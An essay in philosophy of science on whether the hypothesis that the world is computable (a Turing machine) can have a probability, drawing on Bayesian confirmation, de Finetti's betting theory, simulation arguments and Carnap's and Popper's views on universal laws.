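# Whether the claim that the world is a Turing machine can have a probability, and what could test it

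## What it means to say the world is a Turing machine

The claim that the world is a Turing machine is, in its most common form, the hypothesis that everything in the universe follows steps that an idealised computer with a finite program could carry out. Alan Turing described that computer in 1936. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, recount that the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed in 1969 that the physical universe is a digital computer, and that Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each proposed a principle in 1985 that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, calls a mild version of the idea "the default hypothesis in computer science and physics", though nobody has proved it.

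"The world is a Turing machine" is a universal hypothesis, a claim about every member of an unlimited domain or about the world as a whole. Other examples are "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" and any law of nature that allows no exceptions. People disagree about whether such a hypothesis can have a probability, and about which observations could raise or lower it. The answer depends on the exact hypothesis, and "the world is a Turing machine" could mean several things, some of which can be true while others are false.

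### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At each step the machine scans one square. Its current state and the contents of that square determine which symbol it prints there, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. The finite table of these rules is its program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with two states. In the first state it prints 0, moves right and enters the second. In the second state it prints 1, moves right and returns to the first. Starting in the first state on a blank tape, it writes 010101… forever.

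A Turing machine has an endless tape and can run for as long as it needs, so a function can count as computable even if calculating it would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A proof that no Turing machine can do a task is therefore a strong result. If the Turing machine is a fair model of real computers, nobody can ever build a computer that does that task.

An infinite sequence is computable if a single finite program can produce all its terms. The alternating sequence and the digits of π are both computable. Most infinite sequences are not, because there are more sequences than programs. A program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs fit on one list, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No such list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list of them, we can take the first term of the first sequence, the second term of the second, and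 so on, and flip each one. The flipped terms form a sequence that differs from every sequence on the list.

The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. No Turing machine can do this. Suppose a program H could, always giving the correct answer. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever, and otherwise D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such program can exist.

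Every halting question still has an answer. If we write 1 for each program on the list that stops and 0 for each that does not, we get a definite sequence that no program can produce. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that answers every halting question correctly. Hypercomputation is the computation of anything that no Turing machine can compute.

### Four readings of the claim

With these terms in hand, the slogan divides into at least four claims.

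(A) Write down all observations in order, coded as 0s and 1s. The result is a computable sequence.

(B) The laws of nature fix probabilities for observations, and some program can calculate those probabilities to any precision.

(C) No physical device computes a function that Turing machines cannot compute. This is the physical Church–Turing thesis.

(D) The universe runs on a computer. Some machine carries out a computation, and stars and people are patterns in it.

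Many people confuse reading C, the physical Church–Turing thesis, with the Church–Turing thesis proper. The Church–Turing thesis proper concerns what an idealised clerk could work out with paper and pencil by following rules, and Ord classes it as a conceptual claim. The physical thesis is empirical, true under some sets of physical laws and false under others, and it has no agreed formulation. Ord gives an example of something it excludes: a light that flashes at moment number 2ⁿ × 3ᵐ if the nth Turing machine halts on the mth input, and at no other time. Anyone patient enough could use the light to find out whether a given machine halts on a given input.

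Ord also describes a less contrived case, a hypothetical system that alternates between two states, with pauses that grow faster than the Busy Beaver function. For each n, this function gives the longest time that any machine with n states can run before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape and stops at all. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and it eventually outgrows every computable function. An observer could run an n-state machine for as long as the nth pause lasted and conclude, for all n beyond some point, that a machine still running would never stop. Reading C therefore limits how fast a measurable quantity can grow, which is a more recognisably physical claim.

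In a world where the only thing to observe is a fair coin tossed once a second forever, reading B holds because the probability of heads is always one half, but reading A fails with probability 1. The chance that the first n tosses match a particular computable sequence is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chance that all the tosses match it is zero. Since the computable sequences can be put in a list, the chance that the tosses match any of them is at most the sum of these zeros, which is also zero. If quantum chance is genuine and continues forever, the actual world resembles this one, and reading A is very probably false of it even if there are no exotic machines.

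The coin produces an uncomputable sequence, but whether this violates reading C depends on what counts as computing. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* argues that if the result of any physical process counts as "physically computed", the physical thesis "cannot but be false", because random motion alone almost surely breaks it. The natural remedy is to require that a computing device be reliable, giving the right value of a function chosen beforehand every time someone runs it. The coin world then satisfies C, because nobody can use a coin to look up whether program 512 halts.

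Ord's flashing light, by contrast, violates A, B and C. The laws make each flash either certain or impossible, but no program can calculate which.

Reading D does not imply C, nor does it follow from A, B and C together. If a machine with a halting oracle simulates a world and gives its inhabitants a box that passes on the oracle's answers, D is true of that world and C is false. If a world follows a simple computable law with no hardware underneath it, A, B and C are true and D is false. Evidence that nature never exceeds what a Turing machine can compute is therefore not by itself evidence that anything is running nature, and the experiments proposed for detecting a simulation are separate from the search for uncomputable physics.

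### How philosophers and logicians have stated it

Copeland and colleagues base their discussion on the distinction between a universe that is a computer and one that is computable. They believe that Zuse's thesis, which is reading D, is false. A defender would have to show that all known physics could emerge from one underlying computation, find experimental evidence that this computation exists, and explain what hardware carries it out. They put the most weight on the hardware requirement. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by four simple rules, large patterns can work as computers. But Conway first played it with plastic counters on a Go board, and the counters could not themselves be patterns in the game. Likewise, if everything in known physics is a pattern in the universe's computation, the hardware must lie outside known physics, and no candidate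 has independent support. They concede that this does not refute the thesis.

They distinguish three strengths of the claim that the universe is computable. The modest thesis, which is reading C, concerns only physical systems that themselves compute. The bold thesis says that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any required precision. For a deterministic system, that comes close to reading A. For a system that involves chance, "simulate" presumably has to mean reproducing the probabilities, which gives reading B. The super-bold thesis extends to every aspect of a system's behaviour, including questions about its unlimited future, such as whether the solar system is stable. An ordinary computer, idealised to have unlimited memory, is easy to simulate step by step, yet no program can decide in general whether it will ever stop. So a world containing nothing more exotic than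 such a computer can satisfy the bold thesis but not the super-bold one.

They conclude that the modest and bold theses are both open, and that no empirical evidence so far counts against the bold one. The most interesting threat to the modest thesis involves two ordinary computers in an unusual kind of spacetime that general relativity permits. In this spacetime, one computer can run forever, and any signal it sends reaches the other within an hour by the second computer's clock. The first computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. If no signal has arrived after the hour, the program never stops. Whether such a setup is physically possible is controversial. In *Is the whole universe a computer?* (2017), a chapter for a general audience, the same three philosophers call the question "wide open".

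*The Computable Universe Hypothesis* (Szudzik, 2012) gives the most exact formulation. Szudzik starts from the observation that measurements have finitely many digits. A reading on a metre stick, for example, is a whole number of its smallest divisions. Whole numbers can therefore record any observation, and they can also label the possible states of the universe. His hypothesis is that a program can decide which numbers label possible states, and that for each observable quantity a program can calculate its value from the state's label.

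The restriction to whole numbers avoids a problem with an earlier criterion by the logician Georg Kreisel, who required that every observable real number be computable from the data. An unproblematic model of the Earth's orbit fails Kreisel's test, because the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 and no program can always determine which side of the jump an exact time falls on.

Szudzik's hypothesis is deliberately weaker than reading A. In a second 2012 paper, *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, he credits the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen with a stricter version, in which the universe is discrete, deterministic and computable, and observes that current physics does not appear to fit it. His own version allows for chance. One of his models describes a noisy detector that may read 0 or 1 at any moment, whatever it read before. A program can list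 all the model's possible states, but some of its infinite histories are uncomputable. The hypothesis does not by itself specify how likely each history is, so it also falls somewhat short of reading B.

It does imply reading C. Suppose a physical system reliably computes some function. Then for each input, some possible state of the universe contains a record of the input, the output and a sign that the calculation has finished. Every possible state with that input and that sign has the same output. A program can go through the possible states one by one until it finds such a state and then read off the output, so the function is computable. The argument doesn't apply to the noisy detector, because the same input occurs with different outputs.

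### Why a finite history is always computable

Any finite record, however chaotic, is the output of some program, since a program can contain the record and print it. Any function with finitely many inputs is computable for the same reason. For example, the halting problem for the first million programs is computable because some program prints the correct table of a million answers, even if nobody knows which table is correct. So reading A has content only if the history of observations never ends or the claim limits the length of the program.

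Limiting the program's length gives the claim content, because most possible records have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so those programs can produce fewer than one in a million of the records.

The proviso matters because the accessible universe may well be finite. A system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second, and its entropy limits how many bits it can store. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies both limits to everything within the cosmic horizon. It estimates a capacity of about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and radiation, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity also stores information, and at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. The gravitational figure is provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity. Hibbard's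 *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) infers from the 10⁹⁰-bit figure that the universe is a finite state machine, a computer with a fixed amount of memory, with at most 2^(10⁹⁰) states.

In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Aaronson puts the observable universe at about 10¹²² qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. An ordinary computer could then simulate it to high precision in roughly 2^(10¹²²) steps. His figure depends on the Bekenstein bound, a theoretical limit on the information in a bounded region, and on the assumption that the cosmological constant, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, is constant. He describes the result as an upper bound, possibly a very loose one.

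A deterministic machine with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there, so its history is computable even if it never ends. Finite memory doesn't guarantee a computable history if the process involves chance. A coin has only two faces, but an endless run of tosses is almost certainly uncomputable. Making reading A trivially true therefore requires a finite history as well as a finite memory. *Universal Limits on Computation* supports a finite history by arguing that, in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, any computer can process only a finite amount of information in its whole future.

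Neel Krishnaswami, in a comment under Aaronson's post, concluded that the physical Church–Turing thesis might then be vacuous. Ord accepts that limits on infinite processes would make little practical difference in a finite universe, but points out that people normally state the thesis for idealised machines with unlimited matter and time. Stated that way, the thesis is not vacuous, because it is about what the laws of physics would allow if matter and time were unlimited. Observations of the actual universe can bear on it only through what they reveal about those laws.

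### Bayes's rule

The standard account of how evidence bears on a hypothesis is Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. The prior is the probability before the evidence comes in, the posterior is the probability afterwards, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The rule is then

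posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer sees the ten symbols 0101010101 and compares the hypothesis that the two-state machine described earlier is producing them with the hypothesis that a fair coin is. The observer gives the machine starting odds of 1 to 1,000. The machine would produce these symbols with certainty and the coin with probability 1/1,024, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024. The posterior odds are therefore 1,024 to 1,000, which raises the machine's probability from about 0.1 per cent to about 51 per cent. Ten more alternating symbols would raise it above 99.9 per cent. If the observer had started with odds of zero, no number of symbols would have changed them.

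The calculation works because both hypotheses give the evidence a definite probability, which reading A alone does not. Every string of ten symbols is the start of some computable sequence, so "some program produces this" implies nothing about which ten symbols to expect. Applying Bayes's rule requires first dividing the probability of reading A among individual programs. One way to do this is the Solomonoff prior, which gives each program a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits.

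## What a probability for a claim about the whole world could mean

Bayes's rule turns a prior into a posterior, whatever the two numbers measure. Odds of 1 to 1,000 that a two-state machine is producing the symbols might describe how common such machines are in a warehouse, the terms on which somebody would bet, or how confident the observer is. For a claim about the whole world, it matters which of these we mean, because there is no collection of worlds in which to count frequencies, and it is hard to say when a bet would be settled.

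### One world and nothing to count

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in some class that have a given feature. The probability that a newborn is a boy, for example, is the long-run proportion of boys among births. In *The Probability of Induction* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce applied this reading to the universe as a whole. He wrote that we could speak of the relative probability of one arrangement of nature or another "if universes were as plenty as blackberries" and we could shake them up in a bag, draw a sample and count how many had each arrangement. Even then, he added, a higher universe would contain us, and the concept of probability could not apply to that universe's arrangement.

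He applied the point to gravity in a 1903 lecture, *§3. Inductive Reasoning*, arguing that nobody can ask how probable it is that gravity follows an inverse square law until they attach some meaning to "statistics of the characters of possible universes". He compared this with asking for the probability that a shade of colour is red, since shades, unlike red objects, are not individuals that anyone can count.

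Perhaps we could count theories instead of universes, and ask what share of hypotheses like this one have turned out true. Peirce considered that too. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth had asserted that half of all theories are correct, which Peirce thought meaningful but ridiculous, since a phenomenon usually attracts more than two serious rival theories. According to Peirce, Henri Poincaré thought that all theories are wrong. Even if they had agreed on the figures, they would have faced the reference-class problem, which is that a single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. "The world is computable" is a sweeping conjecture about all of nature, and most of those have probably failed. It has also met no contrary evidence so far, and conjectures like that presumably do better. The frequency reading gives no reason to prefer either class.

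A multiverse would supply the missing universes. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, considers the physicist Max Tegmark's most inclusive version, in which every mathematical structure exists as a universe. In that multiverse we are simulated in some universes and not in others, so the only question left is how large each group is. Answering it requires a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to collections of universes and obeys the axioms of probability. Wolpert objects that nobody has explained how to define one. It isn't even clear that the universes form a set, because there may be too many of them for set theory to treat as one.

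Many papers on the simulation hypothesis assume, often tacitly, that every universe is equally probable. Wolpert argues that this is mathematically impossible for the universes he studies. The difficulty arises even in the simple case where universes form an infinite list. If each has the same weight, the weights add up to zero or infinity, but probabilities must add up to 1.

Unequal weights avoid this problem, but the choice of weights can then decide the answer. If each universe's whole history is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and a fair coin picks each term, the computable universes have measure zero, as in the coin world described earlier. If we instead list the programs that print endless sequences and weight them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the computable universes have measure one. Both measures are mathematically sound, and there is no sample of universes that could favour either.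 Peirce had noticed a drawback of the coin's measure. If every arrangement of nature is equally probable, past experience gives no information about the future.

### Counting simulated observers

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument of 2003 takes observers, rather than universes, as its class. Suppose that a fraction f of civilisations eventually simulate their own ancestors, that each of these runs N simulations on average, and that every simulation contains as many people as a civilisation's real early history. There are then fN simulated people for every unsimulated one, and the simulated fraction is

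fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, fN is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. That fraction is small only if fN is small. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach the stage where they could run such simulations, almost none that reach it want to run them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

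In *A patch for the simulation argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) acknowledge a mathematical flaw in the original argument, since most civilisations could run ancestor simulations while most people remained unsimulated. Suppose that 99 civilisations each have an early history of a billion people and simulate it a thousand times, while one other civilisation has 10¹⁷ people and never simulates anyone. Then 99 per cent of civilisations run simulations, but only about one person in a thousand is simulated. One of their two patches assumes that early histories do not differ vastly in length. The other uses our position in history as evidence about which observers resemble us.

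A further step is to treat the fraction as the probability that we ourselves are simulated. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes this step as naive and proposes a calculation based on algorithmic probability instead. The step requires a principle of indifference, under which people who have no information about which observer they are should treat themselves as a random draw from the class. Whether anyone is in that position is debatable, because a person's memories of last night are probably detailed enough that nobody else shares them.

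Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, makes a different complaint, that the popular version of the argument takes the existence of such simulations for granted. He compares two hypotheses. On one, nobody ever runs them, whether through inability or lack of interest. On the other, N simulated realities exist beneath a single unsimulated one, the base reality. He gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. The only evidence is that we exist in some reality or other, which he takes to be certain on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probabilities stay at one half. If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly in the base reality. If people do, our chance of being in it is 1/(N + 1). Averaging the two gives

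P(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)).

With one simulation, the probability that we live in base reality is 75 per cent, and with 999 it is 50.05 per cent. The probability that we are simulated approaches one half as the number of simulations grows but never reaches it. Adding the fact that our civilisation has not yet run any such simulations changes these probabilities only slightly. If each reality that runs simulations runs ten, the probability of base reality with that fact included is about 53 per cent. If we started to run them, that would refute the hypothesis that nobody ever does. It would then be very probable that we are simulated ourselves, provided that simulations run further simulations to many levels.

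The ceiling of one half comes entirely from the prior. If the hypothesis that people run simulations starts at probability q, the probability that we are simulated is qN/(N + 1), which is close to q for large N. Kipping justifies the even split by indifference, and grants that it may be too generous to the more complex hypothesis. But Kipping merged two of Bostrom's three possibilities, and an even split over all three would lower the ceiling to one third. Peirce had made the same objection to indifference using the example of the colour of hair on Saturn. If total ignorance means a probability of one half, then the chance that the colour falls within some region of a colour chart is one half. The same is true of a second, separate region and of the two regions together, which is absurd because the probabilities of separate regions must add.

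The likelihood ratio of 1 is also open to dispute. Some people hold that one's own existence is more probable in a world with more observers. If that probability is proportional to the number of observers, the odds in favour of simulations become N + 1 to 1, and it is again nearly certain that we are simulated.

Even if these disputes were settled, the result would concern only reading D, which neither implies that the world is computable nor follows from its being computable. The fraction of observers who are simulated is therefore not a probability that the world is computable, although observers are a better reference class than universes because they could in principle all live in one world.

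Wolpert also objects that no experiment could show whether any such number was a good one. Meteorologists can assess a forecaster with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average for someone who reports honest and accurate probabilities. Under log loss, one such rule, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 70 per cent incurs a penalty of about 0.51 bits if it rains and 1.74 bits if it stays dry. Over many days, these penalties separate good forecasters from bad ones. For "we are simulated" there may never be an outcome to score. Wolpert anticipates the reply that the number is only a degree of belief, but he finds it hard to see what that would mean without a decision that depends on the number and a loss attached to the decision.

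### Why a bet on computability never pays

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a degree of belief by the bets a person is willing to make. As *On the relation between quantum theory and probability* (2021) explains his view, believing that something will happen one time in four means being willing to stake one dollar against three on it. Two people may reasonably disagree about the odds, provided neither accepts a combination of bets that is sure to lose.

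Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, set out de Finetti's betting game in full. A bookmaker posts a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A gambler then decides how many tickets to buy, or to make the bookmaker buy, at that price. Since the bookmaker does not know whether he will be buying or selling, he has good reason to post a price he considers fair. Suppose he posts 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. The gambler sells him one ticket of each kind, collects 1.20 and pays out 1 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that a bookmaker avoids exposing himself to a sure loss exactly when his prices obey the laws of probability.

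The betting game works only if someone eventually pays, so de Finetti reserved the word "event" for a question whose conditions of verification or refutation "have been fixed in advance". *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) concludes from this that, for him, prior and posterior probabilities can ultimately concern only observable events. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, thinks that almost all interpreters have overlooked this restriction. He had argued in *The World According to De Finetti* (2011) that, for de Finetti, even the conditions of coherence depend on what people can verify.

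A ticket on reading A, which says that the sequence of all observations is computable, fails this test. Any finite record is the start of both computable and uncomputable sequences, so no observations could ever settle the bet. A bet on an exceptionless law can be settled in only one direction. A ticket on "this coin always lands heads" never pays, but a ticket against it pays at the first tails. A bet on the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes could be settled in either direction, by a proof or a counterexample.

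Flaminio and colleagues give a sentence a betting value of zero if neither party can ever reach a state that decides it. The value is zero because a bet on the sentence would never pay out, not because the sentence is certainly false. Its negation can't be decided either, so it also has the value zero, and the two values do not add up to 1. Their formal language is finite and cannot express a claim about infinitely many terms, but extending the rule to reading A seems natural.

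The obvious response is that the bets are imaginary anyway. *Probably a discovery* (2011) defends this view with an example from Laplace, who gave odds of 11,000 to 1 on a result that probably nobody could have checked in his lifetime. The odds still expressed what he believed. But Laplace's bet could be settled after his death. A bet on reading A could be settled only by a judge who had read an infinite sequence to the end, and it's unclear what people would mean by naming a price for such a bet. Berkovitz strengthens the response somewhat by arguing that de Finetti meant betting to measure opinions that people already hold, not to define them. On that interpretation, when a bet can't be settled, we lose the way to measure the opinion, but the opinion may still exist. De Finetti nonetheless gave probabilities only to what people can verify.

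### Hypotheses as summaries of predictions

A better defence of such probabilities needs no bet on the hypothesis itself, only bets on observations, and de Finetti supplied the mathematics for it. Take a coin of unknown bias, where the bias θ is the chance of heads on each toss. Nobody ever sees θ. Suppose, though, that a person's price for any finite run of tosses depends only on how many heads and tails it contains and not on their order, so that heads-heads-tails costs the same as tails-heads-heads. Suppose also that this holds for runs of every length. De Finetti's representation theorem then says that the prices are exactly those of someone who believes in a fixed unknown bias and spreads probability over its possible values in a particular way. The price of a run with h heads and t tails is

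the average of θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ over that spread.

If the spread is even between 0 and 1, the prices of one, two and three heads in a row are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. After one head, the price of another is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. After m heads in a row, it is (m + 1)/(m + 2). Peirce called this formula "downright nonsense" when the statistician Adolphe Quetelet applied it to phenomena in general. In de Finetti's theory, the formula follows from one person's initial spread of opinion and isn't a law about phenomena. Someone with a different spread would post different prices.

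The theorem also works in reverse, so a person's probabilities for the unobservable biases can be recovered from bets that each end after finitely many tosses. For example, if someone gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on to one, two, three and more heads in a row, only the even spread fits. Two people who start with different spreads will usually agree more closely as they see more tosses, although de Finetti denied that they were approaching an objective probability.

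The same method gives content to a universal hypothesis. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1/10 to the hypothesis that the coin has two heads and spreads the rest evenly over the biases. The price of n heads in a row is then

1/10 + 9/10 × 1/(n + 1).

This is 0.19 for nine heads and 0.109 for ninety-nine, and it never falls below 0.1. A ticket on "always heads" never pays, but the weight of that hypothesis sets a lower limit on the prices of tickets on finite runs of heads, which can pay. Without the extra weight, that limit would be zero.

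The order of the symbols matters for computability, so this theorem doesn't apply, but a similar construction does. It uses a person's prices for all finite strings of observations. For each computable sequence, the price of the first n terms approaches a limit as n grows. The sum of these limits over all computable sequences is the person's probability for reading A, so they don't have to bet on computability itself. This probability is zero for someone certain that a fair coin produces the symbols, and 1/1,001 for the observer who gave the two-state machine odds of 1 to 1,000 against the coin.

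Adding up infinitely many probabilities in this way requires an assumption called countable additivity. It says that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Andrei Kolmogorov's standard axioms include it, though he regarded events built from infinitely many simpler ones as ideal, corresponding to nothing in experience. De Finetti did not accept it as a requirement of coherence. If we require only that no finite set of bets leads to a sure loss, the prices for finite strings determine much less. For "always heads" in the example above, any price from 0 to 0.1 is coherent. For reading A, any price from 0 to 1 is coherent, whatever the person's prices for finite strings. No finite observation can prove or rule out that the sequence is computable, so no finite combination of tickets on observations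 limits the price from above or below. The defence therefore succeeds, but only if we assume countable additivity, which is not needed to avoid a sure loss on a finite set of bets.

### When two hypotheses agree on every observation

In the coin example, the prices determine the spread because different biases imply different predictions. But prices can't determine how weight is divided between two hypotheses that give the same probability to every finite string of observations. One such pair is a universe that follows some computable law and a simulation of that universe on a hidden machine that never malfunctions or interferes. A person who gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.7 posts the same prices as a person who gives them 0.7 and 0.3, because only the combined weight affects the predictions. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is always 1, so observations never change their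 relative odds.

The odds between the two hypotheses then depend only on whatever set them at the start, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses or a count of observers. Someone might also care about the difference between the hypotheses for its own sake and act on it. That would supply the decision and the loss that Wolpert asks for, although no observation would ever show whether the decision was a good one. A realist can insist that one of the hypotheses is still true, and that may be so, but the defence based on predictions gives no meaning to the odds between them.

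Computability and its denial can come arbitrarily close to coinciding in this way, but they cannot coincide exactly. There are 2ⁿ sequences that begin with n arbitrary symbols and continue with 0s forever, and all of them are computable. Spreading probability evenly over them gives the first n symbols the same probabilities as a fair coin, so only later symbols could reveal the difference. With countable additivity, no probability distribution over computable sequences matches the coin at every length, because it must give at least one sequence a positive probability, while the coin gives every sequence a probability of zero.

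### Verification and confirmation

Observations verify a hypothesis if they could not all occur were it false. They confirm it, in the sense used here, if they raise its probability. In the example of the coin that may have two heads, ninety-nine heads in a row raise the probability of "always heads" from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent, but they do not verify it, because the next toss could still land tails.

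The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, at first held that a statement had meaning only if some possible experience could verify it or if logic or definitions alone made it true or false. Mathematical conjectures met the second condition, because the positivists counted mathematics as a matter of logic and definitions. Laws of nature met neither, because no finite number of observations verifies a law. Moritz Schlick, who led the group, therefore treated laws as rules for making predictions rather than as statements. De Finetti similarly held that a law remains useful for forecasting but that calling it "true" is meaningless.

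By this strict test, reading A and its denial are both meaningless. Most philosophers thought the test excluded too much, because it also made the laws of physics meaningless. In 1936 Rudolf Carnap, another member of the group, proposed replacing complete verification with confirmation. Observations can confirm reading A. In the earlier example, the ten alternating symbols made the two-state machine more probable, and also made it more probable that the sequence is computable.

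This does not refute someone who denies that reading A has any probability. Confirmation is defined here as a rise in probability, so it requires a prior. The ten symbols confirmed computability only because the observer had already divided some probability among programs.

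## How a universal law can have a probability above zero

Someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, can be almost certain that the next one will be black and still give "all ravens are black" a probability of zero. Several natural-looking priors have this effect. The problem extends to reading A, the claim that the sequence of all observations is computable. With countable additivity, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the individual computable sequences, and the claim that observations will follow any particular one forever is a universal law.

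### Carnap's rule for the next case

Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) treats probability as a logical relation between evidence and a hypothesis, a kind of partial implication. Carnap starts from state-descriptions, each of which specifies the properties every individual has and lacks. He gives each state-description a positive weight. To find the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, he adds up the weights of the state-descriptions in which both are true and divides by the total weight of those in which the evidence is true. For an infinite universe, he takes the limit of this probability in finite universes as the number of individuals grows.

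The weights determine whether anyone can learn from experience. In *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?*, Li compares two choices that both seem impartial. Three ravens, each black or not, have eight state-descriptions. If all eight have equal weight, the third raven has a 1/2 chance of being black even if the first two are black. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of black ravens, from none to three, and split it equally among the arrangements with that number. The first two ravens are then both black with probability 1/3, and all three are black with probability 1/4, so the third has a 3/4 chance of being black if the first two are.

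He later generalised this into a family of rules. If k of the n ravens seen so far are black, the probability that the next one is black is

(k + λγ) / (n + λ),

where γ is the probability of black before any observation, and λ controls how slowly the observed frequency displaces γ. With γ = 1/2 and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2) when every raven so far has been black. An even spread over the biases of a coin gave the same formula earlier. Li credits Carnap with a theorem that makes the family hard to avoid. If the language has at least two predicates, the order of observations makes no difference, and the prediction for each kind depends only on its own count and the total, then the rule must belong to this family.

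### The next million ravens

To find the probability that the next m ravens are all black, we multiply the probabilities for each raven in turn:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. After 1,000 black ravens, the next one is black with probability 0.999. The next 1,000 are all black with probability about 0.5, and the next million with probability about 0.001. For any n, the probability falls to zero as m grows without limit, so no amount of evidence gives a law about endlessly many ravens a positive probability.

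The philosopher Patrick Maher argued that evidence can confirm the law that all ravens are black if the population of ravens is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply with the example of a million ravens. Before any observation, the probability that all of them are black is about one in a million, and after 1,000 black ravens it is about one in a thousand. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* distinguishes between raising a hypothesis's probability and making it high. In this example, the evidence raises the probability a thousandfold, but the observer should still be 99.9 per cent sure that a non-black raven exists.

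Li argues that the law "all ravens are black" gets a probability of zero because the probability of a counterexample falls too slowly. After n black ravens, the probability that the next one is not black is 1/(n + 2), and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. The law has a positive probability only if this sum is finite. Li therefore suggests squaring the counts in Carnap's formula. With γ = 1/2 and λ = 2, the probability that the next raven is not black becomes 1/(n² + 2), the sum is finite, and the law starts with a probability of about 0.19.

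But the squared rule predicts badly when ravens vary in color. If two thirds of them are black, the probability it gives to the next one being black approaches 4/5. The rule also depends on the order of observations, although Li describes it as indifferent to order. It gives black-black-white a probability of 1/18 and black-white-black 1/12. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, instead adds a rule for revising the inductive method itself as evidence comes in, which also allows laws about an infinite domain to have positive probabilities.

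Carnap accepted the zero probability but denied that it mattered. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes, he used fair betting rates to justify the axioms of probability, and nobody has to bet on a law as a whole. An engineer who relies on the laws of physics to build a bridge is betting that this bridge will not be an exception to them, not that they hold everywhere and always. Carnap called the probability that the next case obeys a law the law's instance confirmation, which for the ravens is 0.999.

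That may be all the engineer needs, but a law we know to be false can have an instance confirmation almost as high. After 999 black ravens and one white one, the instance confirmation of "all ravens are black" is still 1,000/1,002, or 0.998. Carnap's reply also doesn't help with reading A, because computability has no instances that a single observation could confirm or violate.

### Popper's argument

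Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that in an infinite universe every law has a logical probability of zero. Langtry (1977) sets out the argument in *Popper on Induction and Independence*. The probability that all ravens are black is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n are black. The argument assumes that each raven has the same probability p of being black, independently of the others, so the first n are all black with probability pⁿ. Unless p is exactly 1, this limit is zero.

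Independence is the assumption to question, because it means that nobody can learn about one raven from another. With p = 1/2, it gives the same probabilities as weighting all state-descriptions equally. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) show in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that the next raven is then black with probability 1/2, however many black ravens have appeared, and that the observer is certain from the start that a non-black raven exists. Popper accepted this, since he denied that any probabilistic principle of induction exists. But anyone who thinks that past ravens are some guide to future ones rejects his assumption of independence.

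Langtry tries to show that independence contradicts Popper's other premises. "Raven 1 is not black" is logically equivalent to the universal claim "anything identical to raven 1 is not black". If Popper's argument applies to that claim, its probability is zero. By symmetry, the same holds for every other raven. It follows that "some raven is not black" has probability zero and "all ravens are black" has probability one, although Popper had concluded that the latter's probability was zero. I think the proof is weaker than it looks, because it treats the claims "if this is raven 1, it is not black", one for each thing in the universe, as independent. Popper had a good reason to deny that they are independent, since only one thing can be raven 1.

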